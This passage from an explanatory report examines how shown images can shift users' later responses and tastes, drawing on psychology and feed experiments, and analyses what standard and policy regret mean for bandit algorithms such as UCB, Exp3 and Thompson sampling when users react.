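If an attractive image makes the next one look better, a system can raise its rewards by choosing the order of images. The images matter less if users tend to repeat their last answer. Experiments that try to separate these explanations have found effects in opposite directions.

In *Simultaneous perceptual and response biases on sequential face attractiveness judgments*, Pegors, Mattar and colleagues (2015) had people alternate between rating a face's attractiveness and rating its hair darkness. A high rating for hair darkness raised the next rating for attractiveness, which suggests a habit of giving similar numbers. But an attractive face lowered the next attractiveness rating, as if the next face looked worse by comparison. This effect, called contrast, was stronger when the first face stayed on the screen longer.

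*Sequential biases on subjective judgments* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2018) found the same two effects when 25 women rated men's faces: a pull towards the previous rating (0.21 in standardised units) and a push away from the previous face (0.11). When faces alternated with ringtones, the rating of a ringtone still pulled the next face's rating towards it, but the ringtone's agreeableness did not push that rating away. The pull was weaker when participants said their ratings aloud, so pressing the same key again may explain part of it.

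Kok and colleagues question whether the hair experiment establishes a response habit. Participants could not recognise the faces from the hair trials afterwards, so they may have paid too little attention to them for a perceptual pull to occur. The faces also appeared for one to four seconds, long enough to produce the contrast effect that follows prolonged viewing.

Kramer and Jones raise a statistical objection to the contrast effect. A face's general attractiveness and the rating that a participant gives it are strongly correlated, at about 0.6 in their data, so it can be hard to separate their effects in a regression that includes both. In their first experiment, such a regression reproduced the usual result, in which each extra point in the previous rating raised the next rating by 0.23 and each extra point in the previous face's general attractiveness lowered it by 0.14. When they entered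 general attractiveness alone, its effect was only 0.03, indistinguishable from zero. They found the same pattern when they reanalysed Huang and colleagues' data.

A passing mood could produce this result without any image affecting the next one's rating. Suppose a participant feels generous for a minute and rates two ordinary faces 6 instead of 5. The first rating then predicts the second but didn't cause it. Now suppose the participant gives a 6 to two faces, one that other people rate 4 and one that they rate 6. The 6 for the less attractive face suggests a more generous mood, so the next rating is likely to be higher after that face. In a regression, this would look like contrast.

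Because the faces came in random order, the simpler regression estimates the effect that matters for a bandit, which is how much showing a more attractive image now changes the next rating. In the first experiment, this effect was almost zero. When the previous face stayed on the screen beside the current one, an extra point of attractiveness in the previous face raised the current face's rating by roughly 0.1 on a ten-point scale. This setting resembles a generator that asks users to compare two images.

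*Sequential effects in facial attractiveness judgments* (Kramer and Pustelnik, 2021) tested separately whether a rating is affected by seeing the previous face or by repeating the previous response. In one task, 62 people looked at a face for three seconds without rating it and then rated a second face. Each extra point of attractiveness in the first face lowered the rating of the second by 0.14. Participants had no previous response to repeat, so this was a contrast effect from seeing the face. In the other task, they selected a random number specified on the screen and then rated a face. Each extra point in the number raised the rating by only 0.02, just short of statistical significance.

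The number task tests only one kind of habit. Participants didn't choose the number, and they had to click an arrow before seeing the face, so the task may not rule out a habit of sticking to one's own last judgment.

Viewing time may explain some of the disagreement. Kramer and Pustelnik point out that studies that showed faces for up to a second generally found a pull towards the previous face, while those that showed them for three seconds or more found contrast. *Sequential effects in preference decision* (Chang, Kim and Cho, 2017) doesn't fit this pattern. It showed artistic photographs for three seconds without asking for a response, and people liked the next photograph more after a more appealing one. However, the second images were neutral and participants had to look for a dot in the first one, and either difference might matter.

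An app's designer therefore can't assume that an attractive image helps the one that follows. A user who spends half a second on each image may like the next one more after seeing an attractive one, while a user who studies each image may like it less. These effects last seconds, so they can distort an algorithm's estimates without changing the user's preferences the next day.

### Coming to like what one believes one chose

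Choosing an image may affect a person for longer than seeing it does. Psychologists have studied how choosing affects preferences since Jack Brehm's experiments of 1956. In the usual experiment, people rate a set of objects, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen object's rating tends to rise and the rejected one's tends to fall. The traditional explanation is that people adjust their preferences to fit their choice.

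Chen and Risen argue in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that people's ratings of two items can move apart after they choose between them, even if their preferences don't change. Suppose someone's true liking is 7 for one painting and 5 for another, but their ratings vary by a point or so each time. They first rate both paintings 6, then have to choose one, and probably pick the one they truly like more. If they do, their next ratings will average 7 for the chosen painting and 5 for the rejected one, because the choice reflected a preference that the first ratings didn't show.

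Chen and Risen demonstrated the problem by having participants rate the paintings twice before choosing between two of them. The ratings of the chosen and rejected paintings still moved apart between the first and second rating, even though participants hadn't chosen yet. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, by Alós-Ferrer and Shi, later showed that the theorem behind the objection is incorrect as Chen and Risen stated it. But the experiment doesn't depend on the theorem, so the older studies still need a control for what a choice reveals about existing preferences.

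Swipe records have the same problem, because a bandit shows more neon to users who already swipe right on it.

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues avoided the problem with a card trick. They showed 40 people 15 pairs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For six of the pairs, participants then picked up the chosen card and explained their choice. In three of these, the experimenter had secretly swapped the cards, so participants were looking at the face they had rejected. They noticed only a third of the swaps, even counting those they mentioned after the experiment, and in the rest they gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

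Participants then chose from the same pairs again, this time without any tricks.

| First round | Chose the same face again |
|---|---|
| No swap | 93% |
| Swap, all cases | 57% |
| Swap, noticed | 83% |
| Swap, not noticed | 44% |

After a swap they hadn't noticed, people picked the face they had originally rejected more often than the one they had chosen. When they rated every face separately at the end, they scored the originally chosen face 1.2 points out of 10 above the rejected one in ordinary pairs, but only 0.2 above it in swapped pairs. Most of the difference came from higher ratings for the rejected face.

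Chen and Risen's objection doesn't apply here. The experimenters decided at random which choices to swap, so a participant's true preference could not determine which face they later believed they had chosen.

Participants also spent longer looking at the rejected face while holding it, and longer exposure alone can increase liking. Johansson and colleagues tested this with another 40 people. Half went through the same card trick without the ratings, and stuck with their first choice in 62% of swapped pairs. The other half were openly given the rejected face to look at for ten seconds, and stuck with their first choice in 78% of those pairs. This suggests that the mistaken belief had an effect beyond exposure. But the difference was barely significant, and the test treated several choices from the same person as independent, so exposure may still explain part of the effect.

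In the comics study, people were similarly unsure about their own past reactions. In every group, they were right at least 90% of the time about whether they had read a comic. In most groups, they were right only about 70% of the time about whether they had rated it 5 or more, and in the blocked order, 58% of the time. Someone who doesn't remember what they liked may rely on what they seem to have picked.

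Johansson and colleagues suggest that this could happen without a trick. Someone who slightly prefers one option may pick another by chance, conclude from this that they like it, and choose it again. In a swipe-driven generator, an accidental right swipe could start the same process, especially if the app responds with similar images and labels them as the user's taste. The experiment doesn't test this case, because its participants also had to explain each choice aloud, which may have strengthened the effect.

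### Do the changes last?

The card-trick experiment took place in a single session, but Johansson and colleagues also describe work that followed people for longer. In a study by Sharot and colleagues (2010), participants believed they were choosing between two holiday destinations that flashed up too briefly to read. The screen had shown only nonsense symbols, so their choices could not have reflected their preferences. They still rated the destination they thought they had chosen higher afterwards, and a follow-up found that some of these changes were still present up to three years later.

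In another study (Coppin et al., 2012), people decided whether to pay for the next smell before knowing what it was. They rated smells they had paid for as more pleasant, immediately and a week later. Johansson and colleagues think this reflects a wish to justify the cost more than an effect of choosing. They also cite an average effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation across four studies designed to meet Chen and Risen's objection. Choosing therefore seems to have a real but modest effect on preferences, which sometimes lasts.

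Online services can study many more people for much longer. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) measured how ads on Google's search pages changed people's willingness to click on later ads. They called a decline in this willingness "ads blindness" and an increase "ads sightedness".

Their basic method has three stages. First, two randomly assigned groups see the same kind of advertisements, to confirm that they behave alike. Next, one group gets a different treatment, such as more advertisements or worse ones. Finally, both groups get the same treatment again. If they still click at different rates, the earlier advertisements must have changed the users' behaviour, which is endogenous drift.

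Users became less inclined to click after seeing or clicking on poor ads, and more inclined after good ones. Google used the results to give quality more weight in its ad auction and to halve the number of ads on its mobile search pages. A test that measured only immediate revenue could have supported showing more ads, because users' reaction took time to develop.

These experiments provide strong evidence that exposure changes later clicks, but not that it changes taste. A person who has clicked on several useless advertisements learns not to expect much from the next one, but may still want the same products as before.

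Changing what people see on social media can change their attitudes. The field experiment in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 US election campaign. For ten days, some participants saw more posts expressing hostility towards political opponents or support for undemocratic behaviour, and others saw fewer. Seeing more of these posts made participants' feelings towards the opposing party about 2 points colder on a 100-point scale, and seeing fewer made them about 2 points warmer.

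*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared X's algorithmic feed with a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards more conservative positions on some current issues, but their party allegiance didn't detectably change. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. Turning off a recommendation system may therefore not fully undo its influence.

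*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) reports four other experiments, with nearly 9,000 people, on a video site built to resemble YouTube. Even making the recommendations much more balanced or much more slanted had limited effects on people's views about policy. The exposure was short, so these results don't rule out slower changes.

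The evidence from feeds therefore suggests that what people are shown can slightly change some attitudes under some conditions. It's hard to say how well this finding applies to taste in images. Political views often rest on years of experience and the views of friends and family, while a preference between two avatar styles may rest on much less. Liu and colleagues chose comics for their experiment partly because they expected most people to have no strong preferences about them. They thought recommendations might have little effect in a domain such as music, where many people do.

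### Four meanings of a changed swipe

Suppose a user who swiped left on neon images last week now swipes right on one. Apart from chance and tiredness, this change has four possible explanations.

- **A shifted perception.** The image looks better or worse because of what the user saw just before it. The same image in a different position would have got a different response.
- **A response habit.** The user has been swiping right and does so again, with little regard to the image.
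- **Learning what one likes.** The user would always have enjoyed this kind of neon image but hadn't seen one before.
- **A changed taste.** The images made the user like something that they would not otherwise have come to like.

The studies differ in which of these they can detect.

| Study | What it can detect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, comics | An effect of order on ratings | Which of the four meanings applies, or whether people were tired |
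| Taubert and colleagues, dating photographs | Perception and habit combined, with evidence that perception plays a part | Changes that last longer than a few images |
| Xia and colleagues, face ratings | A shifted perception | Learning and changed taste |
| Pegors and colleagues and Huang and colleagues, ratings in sequence | Links with the previous rating and the previous face | Whether a passing mood explains both |
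| Kramer and Pustelnik, separate tasks | A shifted perception, and a habit of repeating an assigned number | A habit of repeating one's own judgments, and anything lasting |
| Johansson and colleagues, swapped cards | A change in choices and ratings that lasts through a session | Whether taste changed or people were being consistent with a choice they thought they had made |
| Hohnhold and colleagues, advertisements | A lasting change in clicking | Whether users' tastes changed or only their expectations |
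| Feed experiments | A change in stated attitudes | Whether people learned new facts or came to value different things |

Perception and habit are the easiest to separate from the rest because their effects should fade after a break or when the order of the images changes. Learning and changed taste are much harder to tell apart because both can last and make the user sincerely prefer the new image.

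An experiment could distinguish changed tastes from limited knowledge by showing similar users different images for a month and then showing all of them the full range. The groups' preferences should then move closer together if the first month had only limited what they knew, but remain apart if it had changed their tastes. Google's method comes closest to this because it shows both groups the same advertisements at the end, but it measures willingness to click, not what people would like after seeing everything.

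A bandit receives a reward of 1 in all four cases, so it treats a swipe made out of habit like one that reflects a lasting preference.

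## What does regret measure when the user reacts?

Once an image can change how the user responds to the next one, the chance of a like depends on everything the app has shown so far. Let rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) be the chance that the user likes the image in round t, where a₁, …, aₜ are the styles shown so far, including the current one. The benchmark now needs a history too, either the one the algorithm produced or the one the benchmark itself would have produced. This choice can reverse the ranking of two algorithms.

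### Two histories, two regrets

Standard regret keeps the algorithm's history and changes only the current image:

R(T) = maxₓ Σ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, x) − Σ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

Policy regret gives the benchmark a history of its own, in which the app showed the same style x from the start:

P(T) = maxₓ Σ rₜ(x, …, x) − Σ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

The sums run over the T rounds, and x is the single style with the largest total. If an algorithm chooses at random, both formulas use averages over its choices. If preferences are stationary or drift exogenously, earlier images don't affect rₜ, so the two regrets are equal. If the images do change the user, standard regret scores "always watercolours" without accounting for how those watercolours would have changed the user's preferences.

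The name "policy regret" comes from *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012). An adaptive adversary is anything that reacts to the algorithm's earlier choices, whether or not it means harm, so a user whose taste shifts in response to the images is one. Arora, Dekel and Tewari object that nobody could carry out the standard benchmark. Here, the user would have to react to one sequence of images while the app showed another.

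Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, call the standard definition of regret "clearly inadequate" for adaptive adversaries. They also warn against misunderstanding the guarantee for Exp3, a bandit algorithm that chooses at random and gradually favours the arms that have done well. Exp3 has a guarantee of order √T against adaptive adversaries, but this does not show that users who react are protected, because the guarantee is for standard regret.

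### A style that spoils the next image

Suppose a new user likes style A with probability 1.0 and style B with probability 0.6. Showing A halves the probability that the user likes the next image, whatever its style, and showing B restores the original probabilities. An app that always shows A gets 0.5 likes a round, because each A follows another A. Always showing B gets 0.6. Alternating gets 1.0 for each A and 0.3 for each B, an average of 0.65.

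| What the app shows | Likes in 50 rounds | Standard regret | Policy regret against the best fixed style | Policy regret against alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 25 | 0 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Always B | 30 | 20 | 0 | 2.5 |
| A and B in turn | 32.5 | 5 | −2.5 | 0 |

(The first image of a session finds the user fresh, which would add half a like to the total for always A. The table leaves this out.)

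Always showing A has no standard regret because A beats B by 0.5 to 0.3 in every round, given the user's current state. Always showing B has a standard regret of 20, because each B leaves the user fresh and a fresh user would certainly have liked an A. The worst of the three sessions therefore has the lowest standard regret. Alternating has negative policy regret because it does better than always showing either style.

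UCB tends to drift towards A because it tests each style among images of the other, and A has the higher appeal whichever style came before. After a B, the appeal of A is 1.0 and that of B is 0.6. After an A, the values are 0.5 and 0.3. To remove chance, suppose the user rates each image at exactly its current appeal instead of swiping. With c = 0.5, UCB then shows A 42 times in 50 rounds and B 8 times. It never shows B twice in a row, so it never receives the 0.6 rating that a second B would earn. The ratings total 27.9. In longer sessions UCB tests B less often, and the average rating falls towards 0.5.

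With yes-or-no swipes, luck can break this pattern. A few likes in a row on B can make UCB keep showing it, and B then averages 0.6 a round, more than A does when shown repeatedly. So UCB may settle on the better style even as its standard regret grows by 0.4 a round.

An algorithm with a standard guarantee that holds for reacting users cannot do this. Each time it shows B, its standard regret against A grows by 0.4 if the user is fresh and by 0.2 if not. To keep standard regret sublinear, it must therefore show B in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero. Its earnings then fall to 0.5 a round, which is 0.1 less than it would earn by always showing B. Exp3 has such a guarantee, so in this example it must settle on A in the long run.

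Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) prove in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that keeping either standard or policy regret sublinear can force the other to be linear. In their example, if a player's previous two actions match, repeating that action earns 1/2 and switching earns 1. If the previous two actions differ, the player earns 0. A player who never switches has no policy regret but linear standard regret, because in each round, given the same past actions, switching would have earned 1. Keeping standard regret sublinear requires earning almost nothing, which makes policy regret linear. They also show that this conflict disappears when the opponent runs a learning algorithm whose choices depend little on the last few rounds.

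The payoffs 1.0, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 are ordered as in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Showing A corresponds to defecting, and the user responds like a tit-for-tat player, who copies the other's last move. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) gives a version in which two players who minimise standard regret end up defecting and earn 0.2 each, while two tit-for-tat players earn 0.6 each but have linear standard regret.

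### Making the alternatives look bad

Standard regret is the reward the alternatives would have collected minus the reward the algorithm collected, so an algorithm can lower it by raising its own reward or by reducing theirs. Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe an action that makes the opponent inflict the maximum loss in the next round, whatever the player does then. They write that an algorithm that keeps its regret low by repeating this action "is merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". In an image app, the action would be showing a picture so unpleasant that the user swipes left on the next image, whatever it is. An app that showed only such pictures would collect almost no likes, yet its regret would stop growing, because no other image would have got a like either.

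Always showing A is a milder case. It lowers B's appeal from 0.6 to 0.3, so the standard comparison puts A 10 likes ahead of B over 50 rounds, but showing only B from the start would have earned 5 more likes than showing only A.

### A first impression that never fades

Policy regret avoids this problem, but no algorithm can keep it low for every possible user. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that for any algorithm, some adaptive adversary makes its policy regret grow linearly, even if the benchmark is only the best fixed arm.

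The proof uses a style y that the algorithm shows first with some probability p above zero, and a user who likes the first image whatever its style. If that image was in style y, the user dislikes every later image, and otherwise the user likes them all. The algorithm's choices after the first round therefore make no difference. On average it loses p(T − 1) likes, while a session in any other style would have lost none, so its policy regret is linear in T. Its standard regret is zero because, given the history, all styles would have done equally well in every round.

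With two styles, any algorithm shows one of them first at least half the time. If the user is put off by that style, the algorithm loses at least 24.5 likes on average over 50 rounds. Learning cannot prevent this loss, because only the choice of the first image matters, and the algorithm makes it before the user has swiped on anything.

In an avatar app, this could be someone who sees a grotesque face when they open it and never likes anything it shows afterwards. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every way a user might react, because if the designer opens with a different style, a different kind of user could be put off in the same way. It doesn't imply that such users are common.

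Less extreme users can also defeat a particular algorithm. Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe an opponent that sets each arm's loss equal to Exp3's probability of choosing it in that round, like a user who tires of whatever the app keeps showing. Exp3 ends up choosing all arms about equally often and loses a constant amount per round, whereas choosing any one arm in every round would have led to only a sublinear total loss.

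### Holding each choice for a batch of rounds

A guarantee becomes possible if the user eventually forgets earlier images. An adversary has memory m if its response depends only on the current choice and the m choices before it. In the example with halved appeal, m is 1.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari show how to adapt an existing bandit algorithm to such opponents:

1. The algorithm picks an arm.
2. The app shows that arm for τ rounds in a row, where τ is larger than m.
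3. The algorithm receives the average reward of the batch as if it came from a single round, and picks again.

After the first m rounds of a batch, the user has forgotten everything before it and responds as if the app had shown this style from the start. This is exactly the situation that policy regret uses as its benchmark. If R(J) is the algorithm's standard regret bound over J rounds, the policy regret of the batched version is at most

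τ · R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The algorithm makes only T/τ decisions, but each one counts for τ rounds, which gives the first term. The second term covers the m rounds in each batch when the previous style may still affect the user. The last τ covers an unfinished final batch.

Longer batches reduce the second term but leave fewer decisions to learn from. For Exp3 with k arms, R(J) is √(7Jk ln k), and the best batch length is proportional to the cube root of T. The policy regret is then at most (m + 1)(7k ln k)^(1/3) · T^(2/3), plus smaller terms. This bound is sublinear but grows faster than the √T worst-case bounds for stationary preferences. Ignoring constants, the bound over a million rounds is 10,000 lost likes instead of 1,000.

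Arora, Dekel and Tewari didn't know whether a cleverer method could do better. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) proved that none can by more than logarithmic factors. The proof uses an opponent that subtracts one unit of reward for every change of arm, as a user annoyed by changes of style might. The rewards of all arms rise and fall together at random, and one arm stays ahead by a gap of about T^(−1/3). A player who stays with one arm sees only the common rise and fall, and so learns almost nothing about the gap. Finding the better arm takes about T^(2/3) switches, which lose about T^(2/3) units in total. A player who doesn't find it loses about T^(−1/3) in each of T rounds, which also adds up to about T^(2/3).

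### What batching costs in 50 swipes

For two styles, a memory of one image and 50 swipes, the main term of the regret bound is about 58 likes. A session of 50 swipes can produce at most 50 likes, so the bound guarantees nothing. Always showing A earns 0.1 fewer likes per swipe than always showing B, and the bound, averaged per swipe, does not fall below 0.1 until about 78,000 swipes.

The method also works poorly for a session of this length. The formula gives batches of about two images. In batches of two, A still looks better because it averages 0.75 against B's 0.60 after a batch of B's, and 0.50 against 0.45 after a batch of A's. B has the higher average in both cases only when batches contain at least six images, and the session fits eight full batches of six.

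If the designer knows m, the algorithm can ignore the first m responses in each batch. With batches of two, this leaves 25 usable swipes, with true rates of exactly 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B. That is far too few to tell the rates apart, since a conventional test would need nearly 400 for each style. Malik, Igoe and colleagues (2023), in *Weighted Tallying Bandits*, describe a similar version of UCB, which repeats each arm for the length of the user's memory and records only the last response. They warn that the overhead can raise regret substantially.

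The repetition may also change the user's reaction, which the algorithm is meant to measure. In the experiments in *When twice is better than once*, people came to like items more when they saw them again after a gap, but not when the repeats came back to back. A batch would normally contain different images in the same style, so the result may not carry over. If it does, a batched algorithm could miss a style that people would come to like if they saw it occasionally.

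Even with unlimited time, this method aims only for the best fixed style. In the example it would approach always B's 0.6 a round, not the 0.65 of alternating. The difference can be much larger, as Malik, Li and Singh (2022), in *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits*, show with a user who likes either of two styles unless the previous image was in the same style. Showing one style throughout earns a single like in 50 rounds, and alternating earns 50. Yet showing one style has no policy regret against the best fixed style, because the other style alone would have done just as badly. (Malik, Li and Singh also put its standard regret at zero, but by the formula above it is 49, since the other style would have got a like every time.)

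Complete policy regret compares the algorithm with the best possible sequence of images. This is a more meaningful target for a user who enjoys variety, but it can be impossibly hard to reach. If there are two styles and the user likes an image only after one particular sequence of them, each image added to that sequence doubles the number of sequences to search.

### Does an image's influence on taste run out?

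Malik, Li and Singh argue that bounded memory is a reasonable assumption for recommendations because people forget much of what they have seen. The temporary effects in the face experiments fit this assumption well, since the pull from a previous face lasts seconds. The evidence is mixed on whether changes in taste fit it too.

In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) repeated the swapped-face experiment on a computer and asked participants to rate the faces again about 16 days later. For the 25 people who completed both parts, the table shows how much higher they rated the chosen face than the rejected one, in standard deviations.

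| What participants saw after choosing | Same day | About 16 days later |
|---|---|---|
| The face they had chosen | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| The rejected face, presented as their choice | 0.38 | 0.55 |

The swap had a clear effect on the same day but no detectable effect two weeks later. With only 25 people, the study could have missed a small lasting effect.

But the effects of choosing can last much longer. They lasted a week for smells in *When Flexibility Is Stable* and 2.5 to 3 years for holiday destinations in *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*. Neither study tested the effect of seeing many images in one style, so they give only a rough idea of how long an app's influence might last.

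The theorem measures memory in rounds, so for someone who swipes 50 times a day, an effect that lasts a week means m is 350. The best batch length is then over 1,000 images, or about three weeks of a single style. Even with batches of that length, the bound stays above one lost like per round until about 26,000 swipes, which would take this user more than a year. So even if taste has a bounded memory, the guarantee may be of no use.

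Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues point out that even when both sides have short memories, an early move can affect play well beyond m rounds, because it can change what the opponent does next, which changes what both sides remember later. Similarly, if a user's taste each day depends only on their taste the day before and on that day's images, an image from January can still have some influence in June.

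Several researchers have replaced the fixed cut-off with weaker assumptions. Kumar, Dean and Kleinberg (2022), in *Online Convex Optimization with Unbounded Memory*, let every past decision keep some influence, provided it fades fast enough, and prove a policy regret bound that grows as √T. But their algorithm must be given the way the influence fades and, after each round, how well every other option would have done. They leave to future work the case where the algorithm receives only the result of its own choice, as with a swipe. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, also allows memory that fades geometrically, but assumes that small changes in the algorithm's behaviour cause only small changes in the opponent's response.

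Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*, limit how strongly the opponent reacts instead of how long it remembers. They require that the largest change past choices could make to an option's expected loss, summed over all T rounds, grow no faster than √T. Standard regret and policy regret then differ by at most order √T. Their method also needs to know how every option would have performed. The user in the two-style example reacts too strongly to meet the condition, because the previous image can change A's appeal by 0.5 in every round.

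## What do UCB and Thompson sampling do when exposure raises liking?

In the two-style example, showing A made the user less receptive to the next image. The opposite case, in which each showing of a style makes the user like it more, is closer to the worry about image generators. The algorithm can learn about a style only by showing it, which raises the rate it is trying to estimate. A few lucky early swipes can then decide which style the user comes to like.

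### A user who warms to what they see

Suppose a new user likes images in style A 60% of the time and images in style B 50% of the time. Each showing of a style closes 2% of the remaining gap between the user's liking for it and a ceiling, which is 0.70 for A and 0.90 for B. After n showings of a style, the chance that the user likes the next image in it is

A: 0.70 − 0.10 × 0.98ⁿ

B: 0.90 − 0.40 × 0.98ⁿ

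Showing one style leaves the user's liking for the other unchanged. B passes A's starting level after 15 showings and A's ceiling after 35.

Always showing A gets more likes than always showing B in sessions of 44 rounds or fewer. Over 50 rounds, B is slightly ahead, with about 32.3 likes to A's 31.8. In long sessions B gets nearly 0.2 more likes per round, which adds up to about 185 more over 1,000 rounds. The best arm therefore depends on the horizon, which never happens with stationary preferences.

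Early luck matters most for the greedy algorithm, which stops exploring after one image in each style. With probability 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, the user likes the first A and dislikes the first B, and the algorithm shows A forever. With probability 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, the reverse happens and it shows B forever. So half the time, the first two swipes determine whether the user ends up liking A 70% of the time or B 90% of the time.

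UCB does better in the long run. Suppose again that the user rates each image at exactly its current appeal, which removes chance. With c = 0.5, UCB shows A 30 times and B 20 times in the first 50 rounds. From about round 90 it shows almost only B. With real swipes, a run of bad luck can delay the switch, but UCB's bonus for B keeps growing while it shows A. UCB therefore shows B again, and each showing raises B's appeal a little further.

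In the first 50 rounds, though, UCB earns only 30.1 likes, fewer than it would have earned by always showing either style. *Rising Rested Bandits* (Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò, 2024) uses a theorem by Heidari, Kearns and Roth that no sequence beats the best fixed arm if showing an arm never lowers its reward and doesn't affect the other arms. For this user, an arm's average reward rises with the number of showings, so dividing the rounds between arms leaves each with a lower average than it would have had if shown every round.

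An app that always shows A has no standard regret, because the user never sees B, so B stays at 0.50 in every round. Its policy regret after 1,000 rounds is 185.

### Averages that lag behind the user

UCB and Thompson sampling both estimate a style's appeal from its likes over all past showings, including those from before the user grew to like it. The table gives the expected figures for B if the app keeps showing it.

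| Showings of B | Average so far | Thompson sampling's belief (mean ± standard deviation) | Chance of a like now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.55 | 0.55 ± 0.12 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.65 | 0.64 ± 0.07 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.72 ± 0.04 | 0.85 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.80 ± 0.03 | 0.89 |

After 15 showings, the true chance that the user likes B is half a standard deviation above the mean of Thompson sampling's Beta distribution. After 200, it is more than three standard deviations above, so the distribution gives almost no probability to the true value. The distribution narrows as if every swipe measured the same quantity, even though the user's liking for B keeps rising. Once that liking levels off, the mean slowly catches up.

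The lag matters because it is larger for B, since the user's liking for B rises further than their liking for A. If the app shows the two styles equally often, the user likes B more than A after 21 showings of each, but B's average overtakes A's only after 45. This is why UCB takes about 90 rounds to switch.

Using only recent swipes would reduce the lag but add noise. An average of the last ten swipes is typically off by 0.15 through chance. The rise is also hard for an algorithm to detect within a session. If the app shows B for 50 rounds, the user likes, on average, 58% of the first 25 images and 71% of the next 25. That difference of 13 percentage points is no larger than its standard error.

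### When one arm's success crowds out the other

UCB recovers in this example because likes for A do not change how much the user likes B. If likes for one arm make the user less likely to like the other, UCB may never recover.

Shah, Blanchet and Johari (2019), in *Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities*, prove this for a platform whose satisfied visitors attract similar ones, such as a news site that draws more liberal readers after its liberal articles do well. Each visitor comes once, and the platform can't see what they prefer. The chance that the next visitor prefers arm a is

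(θₐ + likes for a so far)^α ÷ the sum of the same expression over all arms,

where θₐ is the arm's initial popularity and α sets how strongly success attracts like-minded visitors. A visitor who prefers the arm on show likes it with probability μ(a), and any other visitor never does. The benchmark always shows the arm with the highest μ, which gradually fills the audience with people who prefer it.

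The theorem states that under UCB, for any α above zero and any exploration constant, there is a positive probability that the best arm never gets a single like. UCB's regret is then linear. The proof follows what happens when the first few showings of the best arm, A, all meet visitors who prefer B:

1. A's average is zero, so its score consists only of the bonus √(c ln t / N). B's average stays above some positive level.
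2. UCB returns to A only when the bonus reaches B's score, which requires ln t to grow in proportion to N. The waits between showings of A therefore grow exponentially.
3. During each wait B collects likes, so the share of visitors who prefer A shrinks exponentially too.
4. The chances that A finally succeeds shrink so fast that their sum is finite, which leaves a positive probability that all of them fail.

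Whether A ever reaches a visitor who prefers it depends on how quickly the chance of doing so falls from one showing to the next. If the chances are 1/10, 1/100, 1/1,000 and so on, the probability that A never reaches one is 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.999 × …, or about 0.89. If they are 1/10, 1/20, 1/30 and so on, the product shrinks to zero, so A eventually reaches one. UCB's logarithmic rate of exploration makes it efficient when preferences are stationary, but is too slow here.

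More random exploration isn't enough either. Shah and colleagues analyse an algorithm that picks arms at random for a while and then commits to the one with the most likes. During the random phase, an arm that gets more likes early by chance attracts more of its supporters, which biases the comparison. Their algorithm, Balanced Exploration, always shows the arm with the fewest likes until every arm has reached a set number. It then commits to the arm that needed the fewest showings to get there. The comparison is fair because keeping the likes level across arms also keeps the mix of visitors level.

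| Strength of attraction (α) | Lowest achievable regret | UCB | Random exploration, then commit | Balanced Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | ln T | ln T | ln T | close to ln T |
| 0.5 | √(T ln T) | linear | at least √T · ln T | close to √(T ln T) |
| 1 | (ln T)² | linear | at least a power of T | close to (ln T)² |
| 2 | (ln T)² | linear | linear | close to (ln T)² |

When α is 1, even the best algorithm has regret higher than the usual ln T. It needs about ln T likes on the worse arm to establish that the arm is worse, and those likes keep attracting visitors who prefer that arm long afterwards.

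Balanced Exploration suits a platform with many visitors. In the simulations, the two arms have μ values of 0.5 and 0.3. With the published settings and 30,000 visitors, each arm needs 49 likes, which takes a little over 500 visitors. With a horizon of 50, the same rule requires 11 likes per arm, which would take more than twice the length of the session.

In this model, each person's taste stays fixed, but the population changes as people who prefer A stop coming and people who prefer B take their place. The same formula could describe a single user whose mood for a style depends on how often they have liked it before, and UCB would fail there too. But Shah and colleagues don't offer it as a model of one person, and no experiment has shown that tastes follow it. *Incentivized Bandit Learning with Self-Reinforcing User Preferences* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies a related population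 and shows that a platform can keep both regret and payments logarithmic by paying users to try other arms.

### One reader and a news feed

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, do model a single person. A reader has an opinion between −1 and +1 on some issue, and a news site shows one article at a time, either for (+1) or against (−1). After each article, the reader's new opinion is a weighted average:

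new opinion = α × original opinion + β × current opinion + γ × position of the article

The weights add up to 1 (this α is unrelated to the one above). The reader clicks with probability ½ + ½ × opinion × position, so a reader with opinion +0.6 clicks on 80% of articles in favour and 20% of those against. Seeing the headline changes the reader's opinion whether or not they click.

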